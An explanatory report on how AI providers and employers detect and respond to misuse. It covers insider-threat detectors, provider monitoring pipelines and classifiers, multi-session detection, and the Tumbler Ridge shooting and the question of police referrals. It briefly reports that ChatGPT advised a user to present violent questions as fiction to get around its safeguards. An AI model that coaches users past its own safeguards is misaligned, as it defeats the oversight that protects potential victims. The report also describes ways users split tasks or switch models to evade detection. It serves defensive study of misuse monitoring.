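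OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* makes the customer responsible for dealing with users' future intent. An organization that applies has to declare that it has channels for reporting misconduct, regularly reviews who has access, separates sensitive duties, and has a named person responsible for insider threats. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. This is sensible because the laboratory will know that a scientist is in trouble long before OpenAI does. But applicants make the declaration by ticking a box on a form, which doesn't verify that these controls exist. An individual researcher with a Daybreak account may have no employer to make the declaration.

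Organizations can also change or come under pressure. Anthropic says it turns some organizations down partly because someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them, and that it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Checking each employee's identity would not reveal this risk, because the employees might be doing what their government required.

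### Where blocked users go

A determined user who can't get a capability from OpenAI or Anthropic may get it elsewhere. The most obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, so no provider can close the account or read the requests. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Open-weight models may be further behind restricted models, which the public can't use.

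Attackers are already making this move. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Buyers of resold access get the current model, with no lag. Both companies forbid customers from passing on trusted access, and user limits and physical security keys make that harder, but an approved user could still run requests for someone else.

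Displacement is a much weaker objection to limits on data, because a downloaded model contains neither the hospital's patient records nor the police's license plate database. Employers face a milder version of the problem, because staff who find the company's assistant too restricted may paste documents into a personal chatbot account, where the employer can't see what they do. This gives employers a reason to make the approved tool useful for ordinary work and to keep the tightest limits for the few files that need them.

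The benefit of delaying access to a capability by months depends on what defenders can do in that time. Delay helps most with undiscovered software flaws, because once a flaw is fixed, an attacker who later gets a better model can't use it. If defenders with early access fixed 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 27% would be gone after three months and 47% after six. Real progress would be slower wherever people put off installing updates.

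The delay does little against scams, harassment and routine break-ins, for which open models are already good enough. The National Cyber Security Centre found that the recent attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Tighter limits on the best models would not have stopped the attackers who were using open ones. Such limits might still deter an angry former employee who acts on impulse and won't bother to set up another model, but a professional fraud ring will set one up.

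Biological weapons are the hardest case. Raschka and Epoch AI didn't measure the lag in biology. A vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a software update, so a few months' delay would not be enough to prepare a population for a new pathogen. But one attack could kill a great many people, so reducing the number of people who could carry one out is valuable even if the reduction is temporary, though it means honest researchers have to wait for approval.

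## Detecting misuse in logs and conversations

Access limits don't stop the battery engineer from misusing the files her job requires. The manufacturer has to catch her by how she uses them, and most of the evidence will be in its logs.

Suppose the log records that at 9:40 p.m. on a Tuesday, the engineer asked the assistant to summarize the test results for the new cell and list the suppliers, and that the assistant opened nine files, three of them from the purchasing department. A security team can check this record against fixed rules, compare it with what she or her colleagues normally do, or run it through a model trained on past examples of misuse.

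### One record through each detector

A fixed rule is a condition written in advance. A rule against opening more than 50 files a day would not flag this record, but a rule against anyone outside purchasing opening supplier files would raise an alert, and the security team could tell the engineer why.

Rules catch only the misuse that their writers anticipated. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Google has used against insider threats since 2018. The paper says that rules work very well against known behavior, but that attackers' methods and a company's own systems change too fast for rules to cover everything. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse experience at CrowdStrike, an American security company, whose rules against abuse of its own software produced too many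 false positives and found little real abuse. The paper's example is an alert for access from a non-standard browser, which is unusual but not harmful in itself.

An anomaly detector looks for departures from normal activity, so somebody has to define normal. CrowdStrike uses each user's own past. For a user u and a browser attribute x, such as "Firefox", it calculates

P(x | u) = (N(x, u) + α) / (N(u) + 1)

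where N(x, u) is the number of the user's past events with that attribute, N(u) is the number of all the user's past events, and α is a small number that keeps new attributes from scoring exactly zero. If a user has 200 past events, all in Chrome, and α is 0.005, another Chrome event scores 0.995 and a first Firefox event scores about 0.00002. The manufacturer could do the same with folders and hours. The purchasing files would stand out if the engineer had never opened any before, but so would half of what she opened in the first week of a new project.

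Google also compares people with their colleagues. One part of Facade's neural network converts facts about an employee, such as role, team and meetings, into a list of numbers. Another part does the same for a file, using the history of who has opened it. Google trains the network to produce lists that are close together for real accesses and far apart for made-up pairings of people and files, so it needs no examples of attacks. The distance between the lists is the anomaly score. The supplier files would probably score high for the engineer, unless she works closely with purchasing. If several of her teammates had opened similar files at about the same time, Facade would drop the alert, because people who do the same thing at once usually have a business reason.

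A trained classifier learns from labeled examples which features tend to accompany misuse. From hundreds of past thefts, it might learn that they often involve both evening work and supplier lists, but the manufacturer may know of only two thefts. Kantchelian and colleagues decided against this approach because such a classifier detects only patterns that resemble its training examples, and the next insider will probably do something different.

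Language models can detect misuse in two ways. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) studied models trained on written records of harmless workers' days. These models give a day a high anomaly score when they predict its text poorly. A security team can also give its logs to a general-purpose model and ask for a verdict and the evidence for it. Both kinds of detector can use the wording of a user's request, such as "list the suppliers", which a count of files leaves out.

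### High scores on an invented company

Most published detectors have never run in a real company. Researchers usually test them on the CERT dataset, for which Carnegie Mellon University simulated about a year and a half of logs from an imaginary organization. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), release r4.2 has 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities. Experts inserted 7,316 malicious activities for 70 of the employees, so 7% of the staff and about one activity in 4,500 are malicious. Release r5.2 has 2,000 employees, 99 of them malicious, and 79.9 million activities. The labels are slightly uncertain. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) counts 7,323 malicious activities in r4.2, and Angdembay had to correct the released calendars of incidents before using them.

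Detectors often score very well on the CERT dataset. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, cites an accuracy of 96.61% for the detector in *User-Based Sequential Modeling*. A detector that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 93% on release r4.2 if counted by employee, and 99.98% if counted by activity. Flynt also cites F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with precision (positive predictive value) and reach 1 only when both are perfect. Existing methods averaged 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer set of simulated logs with 15 types of attack. Yet the best result Flynt knew of on CERT's release r6.2 was 0.89, so scores seem to depend a good deal on the release and the scoring method.

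The dataset's main weakness is how it simulates innocent employees. Its creators generated the employees' behavior by randomly sampling from assumed probabilities, but Kantchelian and colleagues find that real employees are far more varied and unpredictable. A detector that rarely flags the simulated employees could therefore flag many real innocent ones. The attacks also follow scripts that researchers have had years to study, and the 7% base rate is far higher than an ordinary firm's.

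Some workers in Angdembay's study also apparently got high scores because their profiles were hard to predict, whatever they had done that day. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen incident day gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal day, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The study's main detector had an AUROC of 0.663. The AUROC rose to 0.843 when Angdembay counted only how well the model predicted behavior and left out its predictions of profile fields such as the calendar, the worker's place in the organization and simulated personality. The profile fields alone scored 0.464. The trained model also rated identical behavior as more anomalous when another user's profile was swapped in.

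Flynt built a simulation of 51 days of activity with 2,904 log records, 106 of which belonged to three insiders, and tested ten general-purpose language models on it. Models with equally accurate final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how many harmless records they flagged along the way. In one scenario, an attacker used a phone call to take over a colleague's account, and the weaker models detected the attack but attributed it to the colleague.

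### How real incidents came to light

In the sabotage study by Keeney and colleagues, organizations mostly discovered attacks because something had visibly gone wrong. Irregularities in the system or its information led to the discovery of 63% of the incidents, and system failures led to the discovery of 42%, with some overlap. People outside the security staff, including customers and supervisors, detected 71% of the incidents. However, sabotage is unusually easy to notice because it disrupts normal work, as when someone deletes a billing system and bills stop going out. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the engineer's employer could not count on a visible failure to reveal the copying.

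Logs were much more useful for identifying the attackers. System logs, most often records of remote access, helped identify 70% of the saboteurs, although 76% had taken steps to hide their identity or their actions. Investigators identified three-quarters of the insiders through manual procedures alone. In one case, a new administrator noticed somebody probing the network and tightened its security, but a former consultant still got in. Several weeks later, investigators traced the logs to the consultant's home computer. In 92% of the cases where insiders had used someone else's account or a secret one, nothing about the account had looked suspicious before the first attack.

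Automated detection has improved since these incidents. In the most realistic published test, Google asked 15 employees with an interest in security to look for sensitive information outside their normal work, on subjects such as unreleased hardware and AI research, while the rest of the company worked as usual. Google's detection system, Facade, ranked everyone in the company each day by how unusual their activity had been over the past week. If analysts had investigated the ten highest-ranked people each day, skipping anyone they had checked in the previous week, they would have reached three or four of the 15.

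Finding three or four of the 15 attackers is impressive in a company of more than 100,000 people, where ten names drawn at random would almost never include one. Still, 11 or 12 went unnoticed. Kantchelian and colleagues emphasize that fewer than 0.01% of employees are wrongly flagged each day, but that rate is low mostly because they chose to check only ten people. They also optimistically assumed that an analyst who looked at an attacker would recognize one.

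Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade can't detect malicious actions that look like a person's everyday work, and that Google relies on other defenses for those. Facade might flag the battery engineer's access to the supplier files, but her access to her own project's test results would look normal for as long as she kept her job.

CrowdStrike's evidence also comes from a working system. Its detector first discards ordinary events, then scores the rest using risk factors that investigators ranked by hand. For example, a link to a known attacker counts heavily, while creating a new user counts slightly. Compared with the old rules, the detector covered 35% more of the known abuse and produced 30% fewer alerts a month. The known cases came from the old rules, investigators, and exercises the company staged, so these figures don't measure how much abuse both systems missed. The figures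 also include outsiders using stolen accounts, who are likely to have unfamiliar browsers and locations. The detector would have less evidence against an authorized user working from their usual browser and location.

### How providers read conversations

An AI provider has fewer kinds of records than an employer but far more examples of misuse to learn from, so it relies more on trained classifiers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each a version of Claude prompted or trained to look for one type of violation. If a classifier detects an apparent attempt to write spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from replying.

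The first check for misuse must be fast and use little compute because it runs on all traffic. Reflection AI, a model developer, built a monitor that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) instead of the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor, trained on more than a million labeled chunks of AI agents' work, caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. It slowed the system by only 0.6% when it ran on an extra processor. The monitor was set to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions, so a service with a million harmless sessions a day could get 50,000 false alerts daily. That is tolerable if an alert only triggers a second automated check.

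OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated tools flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behavior over time. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI says it uses people because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance.

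Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, also scores patterns in a customer's traffic, based on how often its classifiers find harmful content, how severe that content is, and whether the misuse seems intentional, for example because the customer repeatedly tries to get around the safeguards. By default, another AI model may check the flagged material. Employees review it when the automated check isn't confident enough or isn't available. Microsoft then emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem.

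The customer that deploys an AI system is often a company with thousands of users. A hospital that learns only that somebody misused its assistant still has to find out which employee did it. Microsoft can list potentially abusive users for the deployer if the deployer sends user information with each request. Otherwise, the deployer gets an alert that doesn't identify the user.

None of these companies' descriptions gives an error rate for the whole pipeline. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It is hard to tell whether this reflects good detection without knowing how many of the bans were mistakes or how many misusers kept their accounts. The bans also cover violations of the company's terms of service and its rules on supported countries, so many of the banned users may never have tried to harm anyone.

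### Messages, conversations and accounts

A single request to click a button on a web page is harmless, but ten thousand of them could be a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by faking interest in their ads. They could also be ordinary software testing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem after it enabled Claude to operate a computer. A model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). It then summarizes hundreds of those summaries, usually from one user, and reports any harmful pattern along with the interactions that support it. If a reviewer agrees that the report looks worrying, they read those interactions and a random sample of others.

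The company's staff compared the short summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. The report on a whole account is harder to check because it contains more inference. The method also found users trying to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its instructions had not covered. Excluding activity by people hired to test the safeguards, the worst behavior it had found by early 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam.

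*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much detectors gain from looking across sessions. It used 336 scenarios, drawn from real ChatGPT conversations and simulated attacks in which a user pursued one harmful goal through separate sessions. A language model that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks. A detector that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together caught 72.0%. The paper's own method, also called Magnet, caught 75.0%.

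Magnet keeps an inventory of what a user has obtained. Experts first list the components of each harmful project. A language model then reads only the AI's replies and notes which components each session produced. If session 1 yields components A and C and session 2 yields C and D, the inventory is A, C and D. Magnet flags the user once the inventory covers a chosen fraction of any listed project's components. Isak and Dressman deliberately ignore the user's stated reasons because anyone can claim to be a student.

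This makes the detector harder to fool, but it also discards information that could show a user is innocent. A web developer who builds login pages and writes customer emails for a living will collect several parts of a phishing kit, the fake website and messages that criminals use to steal passwords. The inventory never shrinks, so long-term customers have had far more time to fill it than new ones. Experts also have to list each harmful project in advance, and the study's attacks covered only phishing and firebombs.

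Magnet's precision was about 95%, but attacks were common in this test. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about six of the 168 harmless ones, or 3.6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 36,000 of a million harmless users.

OpenAI carries some information from one conversation to the next, mainly to change how ChatGPT responds. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In its own tests of difficult cases that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm, though it didn't publish the starting rates. The notes scored well for factual accuracy, averaging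 4.34 out of 5, but a mistaken note could make ChatGPT more guarded with a user who has no idea why.

Scoring a whole account creates other risks. Heavy users accumulate more false alerts because they have more conversations. Two people who share an account get one score. A thief who takes over an account leaves the owner with a damaging history, and Flynt's weaker models show that an automated reviewer may well blame the owner. Scores that fade with time would reduce some of these problems, but they would also make it easier to get away with a slow plan. Users can also spread their activity over several accounts, so even a complete history of one account may show only part of what someone is doing.

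### Finding patterns without reading everything

All of this requires keeping conversations, or at least notes about them, and many customers don't want that. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider stores neither their requests nor the replies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that safety systems compatible with these agreements examine each interaction separately, although some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Anthropic responded by requiring business customers of its strongest models to accept 30 days of storage, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August.

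OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to detect misuse without needing access to customers' conversations. *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, from Help Net Security, describes Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI is testing. The conversations stay on customer-controlled infrastructure, and a version in development would store them with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns and send OpenAI only a limited safety signal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement in which the logs can be stored in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen logins, then sends its flags to the customer's staff for review.

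Sending flags to the employer could work better than review by the provider, because an employer's own staff know who has just resigned. But these flags concern things like cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a request to summarize battery tests would probably not raise one. It is also a poor safeguard when the people who receive the flags are involved in the misuse. Neither company has published detection rates for its system, so it isn't clear how much the added privacy reduces accuracy. Microsoft lets some approved customers opt out of human review and warns that detection may then be less accurate.

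A provider can also study misuse without trying to identify individuals. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations from many users into broad topics, which could show, for example, that questions about fake invoices had tripled in a month. Such a trend helps the company decide which classifier to build next. Grouping conversations is much less intrusive than scoring accounts, but it won't identify who is sending the invoices.

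### Four people with the same question

Suppose four people ask a chatbot how long a company would take to notice that an administrator had deleted its records. One is writing a novel, one tests companies' security for a living, one is furious with his manager, and one plans to delete the records.

| | In the conversation | In months of history | Outside the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | A character, a scene, an invented company | Drafts of other chapters | A manuscript |
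| Security researcher | Precise technical terms | Similar questions about many systems | A contract with the system's owner |
| Angry employee | Insults and a wish to see the firm suffer | The same complaint every few weeks, with no technical questions | A colleague who has heard it all before |
| Planner | A polite, neutral question | One real company, its actual backup schedule, and a date | Changes to the backups in the employer's logs |

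A filter for hostile words would flag the angry employee, who is harmless, and an inventory of capabilities would probably flag the security researcher, who has learned more about attacks than the other three combined. The planner's message is the least remarkable of the four.

In real chat traffic, a message's wording can be a misleading sign of misuse. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of how people treat chatbots, compared a list of abusive and manipulative phrases with a standard moderation classifier. The list flagged 2.12% of users' messages and the classifier flagged 3.65%, but only about 0.8% were flagged by both. The list caught attempts to override the chatbot's rules, which contain nothing offensive. The classifier caught offensive content, but in a sample of 223 messages that it alone had flagged, only 8.1% were abusive toward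 the chatbot. Many of the others asked it to produce something offensive. People who harm others may differ from people who insult chatbots, but detecting either requires more than checking for particular words.

A user's messages are most revealing when they include details that the stated purpose doesn't require. For example, a novelist seldom needs a real company's backup schedule. The order of the questions can also be a sign of misuse, if they move from whether something is possible to when to do it. These signs are reasonable grounds for a closer look, but they don't prove misuse, because a conscientious novelist may research a real company and a security researcher has to do so.

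Users largely control what their language hides. The planner can say he is writing a novel, invent a character for it, and keep his anger out of the conversation. Flynt's simulation includes a disgruntled employee who writes passive-aggressive messages and a malicious one who writes deliberately neutral ones. The designer chose these behaviors, so they don't prove that real insiders act this way, but the saboteurs also seldom put their grievances in writing. The information in the right-hand column of the table would often settle the matter, but a provider can see almost none of it.

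### What a deployer should demand

A vendor will usually offer an accuracy figure or an AUROC. Neither measures the share of misusers that two analysts with time for ten reviews a day would find, which is more useful to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can measure that share as Google did. It could ask 15 volunteers to collect files they don't need, without telling the analysts who they are, and count how many the analysts reach. Some of the volunteers should stick to files from their own projects, because the engineer does this and Facade is weakest at detecting it. The test should use the manufacturer's own logs, because a detector that did well on an invented company may not do well on the manufacturer's staff.

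Detecting misuse is also much less useful after the damage is done, since a late flag can't recover stolen data, for example. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 simulated conversations between users, AI agents and outside tools. In some, the user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. They tested whether monitors flagged the harmful conversations, and whether the first flag came after the agent's first harmful step but before the task was complete. The monitors separated harmful from harmless conversations very well, with an AUROC of up to 0.95 for the divided tasks, but all of them were poor at raising the first flag within that window. Some flags came too early to justify stopping anything.

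The manufacturer can naturally measure detection delay by the number of files lost. The engineer takes about 40 files over three weeks. If she takes them at a steady pace, an analyst who checks her records on the second working day could save more than 35 of them. By the last day, an analyst could only help with legal action. A vendor should be able to report how much a typical misuser in its tests had taken before the first alert, and the manufacturer should add the time its analysts need to get to that alert.

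Finally, a deployer needs error rates for different groups of users, because an acceptable average can hide a group that receives most of the false alerts. Suppose the manufacturer has 9,000 employees on the day shift and 1,000 on the night shift, and its detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the day shift and 5.5% of the night shift. The overall rate is exactly 1%, with 45 false alerts for the day shift and 55 for the night shift. A night-shift employee would be 11 times as likely as a day-shift employee to face an unwarranted review, perhaps only because the detector had learned to treat daytime work as normal.

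Angdembay's results suggest that such differences can arise unintentionally. New employees, part-time staff and people writing in a second language are also worth checking. The analysts already record which alerts turned out to be false, so the calculation is simple once someone adds the flagged person's group. Small groups need several months of data, since one false alert in a team of 50 is already 2%.

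## Deciding what to do about a flagged user

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old who had held the account killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

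OpenAI had detected the misuse of that account eight months before the attack, so most of the dispute since then has concerned its response.

### What OpenAI decided, and what the lawsuits allege

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the shooting. Human reviewers had considered referring the account to the police but had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. Once the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users who return had missed.

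The letter says OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. In April, chief executive Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

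Hindsight makes it easy to say that the new criteria would catch this account. A better test would be to apply them to every account OpenAI banned for violence that summer, without telling the reviewers which one was the shooter's, and count the referrals. Osman (2026) reports that the AI minister made a similar request in March, when he wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

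Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco in April, and 30 people who were at the school during the shooting sued in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the decision, and denied that public relations played any role.

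British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit on September 21. According to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, a consultant's analysis of the complaint, the suit seeks to recover public spending, including on policing, health care and a replacement school. One of its eight claims is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. Another is that the company publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, but did so carelessly.

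By mid-November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all of them. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports OpenAI's arguments that it had no duty to warn and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games. On December 3 the judge ordered most of the shooter's chat logs to be released on December 8. She has not decided whether the allegations are true or whether OpenAI broke any law.

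Even by OpenAI's own description, its referral threshold and its ban worked badly together. A company that refers only imminent threats has to keep watching the ones that aren't imminent yet, and this attack was still eight months away. After banning the account, OpenAI could keep watching the user only if it recognized her when she came back, which it failed to do.

### Eight responses and their side effects

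A provider or employer can do a good deal between ignoring an alert and calling the police.

| Response | What it can achieve | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Withholds one piece of help, at little cost to an innocent user | The user rewords the request or tries another model |
| Warning | Shows the user that somebody enforces the rule | A committed misuser learns to hide better |
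| Reduced capability | Removes the dangerous help and keeps the account in view | Honest users lose help they need, perhaps without knowing why |
| Human contact | Can uncover an innocent explanation, or a problem that someone can help with | The user may feel accused, or destroy evidence |
| Suspension | Gives reviewers time before they decide | An innocent user may miss a deadline or lose income |
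| Ban or dismissal | Ends access through that account or job | The operator loses sight of the person, who may now have a grievance |
| Notice to an employer or family | Reaches people who know the user | It may reach an accomplice, an abuser or the intended victim |
| Referral | Brings in people who can visit, search and check for weapons | Police may do nothing, or may arrest or hurt someone harmless |

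Refusals can fail even when the model works as designed, because a user can present a plan as fiction. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that in the Tumbler Ridge case, ChatGPT had advised the shooter to describe mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical to get around its safeguards.

A provider can avoid judging individuals by reducing a capability for a whole group. In October, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give users it believes to be under 18 less practical information about weapons, even if they show no violent intent. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) also describes a plan to let ChatGPT end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person. Ending the chat withholds help, but it also cuts off an angry person who may have nobody else to talk to at that hour.

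Employers can contact a flagged user much more easily. If an alert shows that the battery manufacturer's engineer has opened supplier files, her manager can ask why she needs them. The security team should copy the logs first, in case she is stealing the files. It should reach her by phone or in person, in case someone else has taken over her account. If her answer makes no sense, the team can block exports while it investigates. Firing her immediately would not recover the summaries she has already taken home.

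Dismissing a suspect can also provoke sabotage. Losing a job was the most common trigger in the sabotage study, and the critical pathway includes a clumsy response by the organization among the causes of an attack. An employer that has to dismiss someone should block every way the person could get into its systems before the dismissal meeting, and treat them decently during it. A provider that bans a user can give reasons and hear an appeal, as OpenAI says it does.

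Notifying the family may help a teenager in crisis. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, and it shares only what the parents need to know to keep the teenager safe. In April it also announced a feature that would let adults choose a contact for such notices. These arrangements are harder to justify when the danger is violence, because relatives may be the targets. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's first victims were her mother and half-brother. A relative may need a warning about their own safety, which is different from a request to keep an eye on the user.

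Sometimes the person in danger contacts the provider first. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that she reported a user who was stalking her, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but neither followed up nor restricted the account. The user was later charged with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If her account is accurate, OpenAI had evidence from outside the conversation, which is rare and should count for more than another worrying message from the user.

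### A warning email that worked

The best evidence on warnings comes from a hospital study, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022, JAMA Network Open). It followed 444 employees of a large academic medical center whom a monitoring system had flagged for opening patients' records without authorization. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them and sent nothing to the other 225. Four of the warned employees (2%) opened records without authorization again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

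The warning therefore cut repeat offenses by about 95%. For every 100 emails it sent, the hospital stopped about 38 people from doing it again. Around 60 of the 100 would have stopped anyway, but an unnecessary email does them little harm.

The trial was not randomized, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, though a difference large enough to explain this gap is hard to imagine. One of the researchers, Culbertson, ran a company that sells this kind of monitoring. The result also counts only the repeat offenses the system detected. An employee who learned from the email that the hospital was watching might have asked a colleague to open the next record.

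The finding should apply well to the ward clerk who uses an AI assistant to look up a former partner. The hospital knows who the clerk is and can prove what they opened, and the clerk has a job to lose. Many employees who snoop are probably curious, or think that nobody minds, and an email corrects that impression. An email is less likely to deter the clerk if the custody case matters more to them than the job, and it doesn't protect the former partner if the clerk has already found her address.

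A chatbot provider should expect less from warnings. Its users can open another account or switch to another service, and many already know that fraud is against the rules. The Cambodian scammers would have treated a warning as an obstacle to work around. If a provider's only response to someone planning an attack is a warning, it may do more harm than good, because the person learns that the provider is watching and nobody else learns about the plan. Warnings might work better for people who misuse a chatbot on impulse, such as someone drafting a cruel message to an ex late at night. A provider could test this by warning a random half of the users it flags for minor violations and comparing how often each half repeats them, including from new accounts.

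### Making a threat and posing one

Deciding how dangerous a particular person is requires a different method from flagging an account. The US Secret Service developed structured threat assessment by studying people who attacked public figures, and later applied it to schools. *Threat Assessment in Schools* (Fein, Vossekuil et al., 2002) distinguishes between making a threat and posing one. A boy who shouts that he will kill his teacher has made a threat but may not intend to act on it, while a boy who quietly collects weapons and studies the school's timetable poses a threat even if he never mentions it.

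A companion study by Vossekuil, Fein and colleagues (2002) of 37 American school attacks shows why the difference matters. Only 17% of the 41 attackers had directly threatened their targets, but in 81% of the attacks at least one other person knew the attacker was considering or planning something. Like the insider studies, this one started from known attacks, so it can't show how many students alarm their friends and never hurt anyone.

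In an assessment, the team usually starts by checking whether anyone is in immediate danger. It then gathers facts from sources such as family, teachers, friends and police records. It asks about the person's grievance, interest in earlier attacks, preparations, access to weapons and state of mind, and whether the person has an adult they trust. It looks for reasons to worry less as well as more. Finally, it makes a plan to reduce the risk, which might include counseling, removing guns from the home or changing a class schedule, and later checks whether the plan is working.

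The strongest test of this approach is *A Randomized Controlled Study of the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines* (Cornell, Allen and Fan, 2012). It randomly assigned 40 schools either to use a structured process or to carry on as before, and followed 201 students who had made threats. Students in schools that used the process were more likely to get counseling and less likely to get a long suspension. School attacks are far too rare for a trial of this size to show whether the process prevents them, but the trial shows that schools can take threats seriously without expelling everyone who makes one.

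An AI provider can complete only part of such an assessment. In the four-person example from the last section, the planner poses a threat even though he asks his question politely and, unlike the angry employee, never makes one. The provider can look for preparation, a real target and a date, and give those more weight than angry language. It can't find out whether the planner owns a gun or his sister is worried about him.

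Somebody near the user has to do the rest, so a referral is better understood as a request for an assessment than as a finding of guilt. It doesn't have to go to the police. After the shooting, Canadian officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decided whether to notify the police, according to CIPPIC, an internet policy clinic at the University of Ottawa. The experts would still need permission to gather facts from outside the conversation, because otherwise they would have only the same text as OpenAI's reviewers.

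### Two ways to be wrong

Any threshold for referring users to the police leads to two kinds of error. If the provider refers too few users, somebody may die in an attack that the police could have prevented. If it refers too many, armed officers may visit harmless people, who may lose a job or custody of a child, and the police have less time for dangerous users.

We can write the choice as an inequality. Let p be the probability that the user will attack if nobody intervenes, e the chance that a referral prevents the attack, H the harm the attack would do, and W the harm of wrongly referring someone. A referral does more good than harm on average when

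p × e × H > (1 − p) × W

Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = W / (e × H + W)

Suppose an attack would do 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful referral, and a referral has a 10% chance of preventing it. Then e × H is 1,000 times W, and p* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the chance of prevention were 1%, p* would be about 1%.

These inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why a low threshold is tempting. In the earlier example of a service with a billion users, about 8% of the cases left after human review were real. By either break-even point, the service should refer all the remaining cases, even though about 10,000 of the people referred would be harmless. If planners were ten times rarer, fewer than 1% of the remaining cases would be real, and whether to refer them would depend on how good the police were at preventing attacks.

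The calculation also leaves out that each referral becomes less likely to prevent an attack as the number of referrals grows. An officer who can visit everyone named in three reports a month may only skim the reports when there are 300. A provider that refers a doubtful case to protect itself therefore makes every other referral a little less useful, including those from its competitors.

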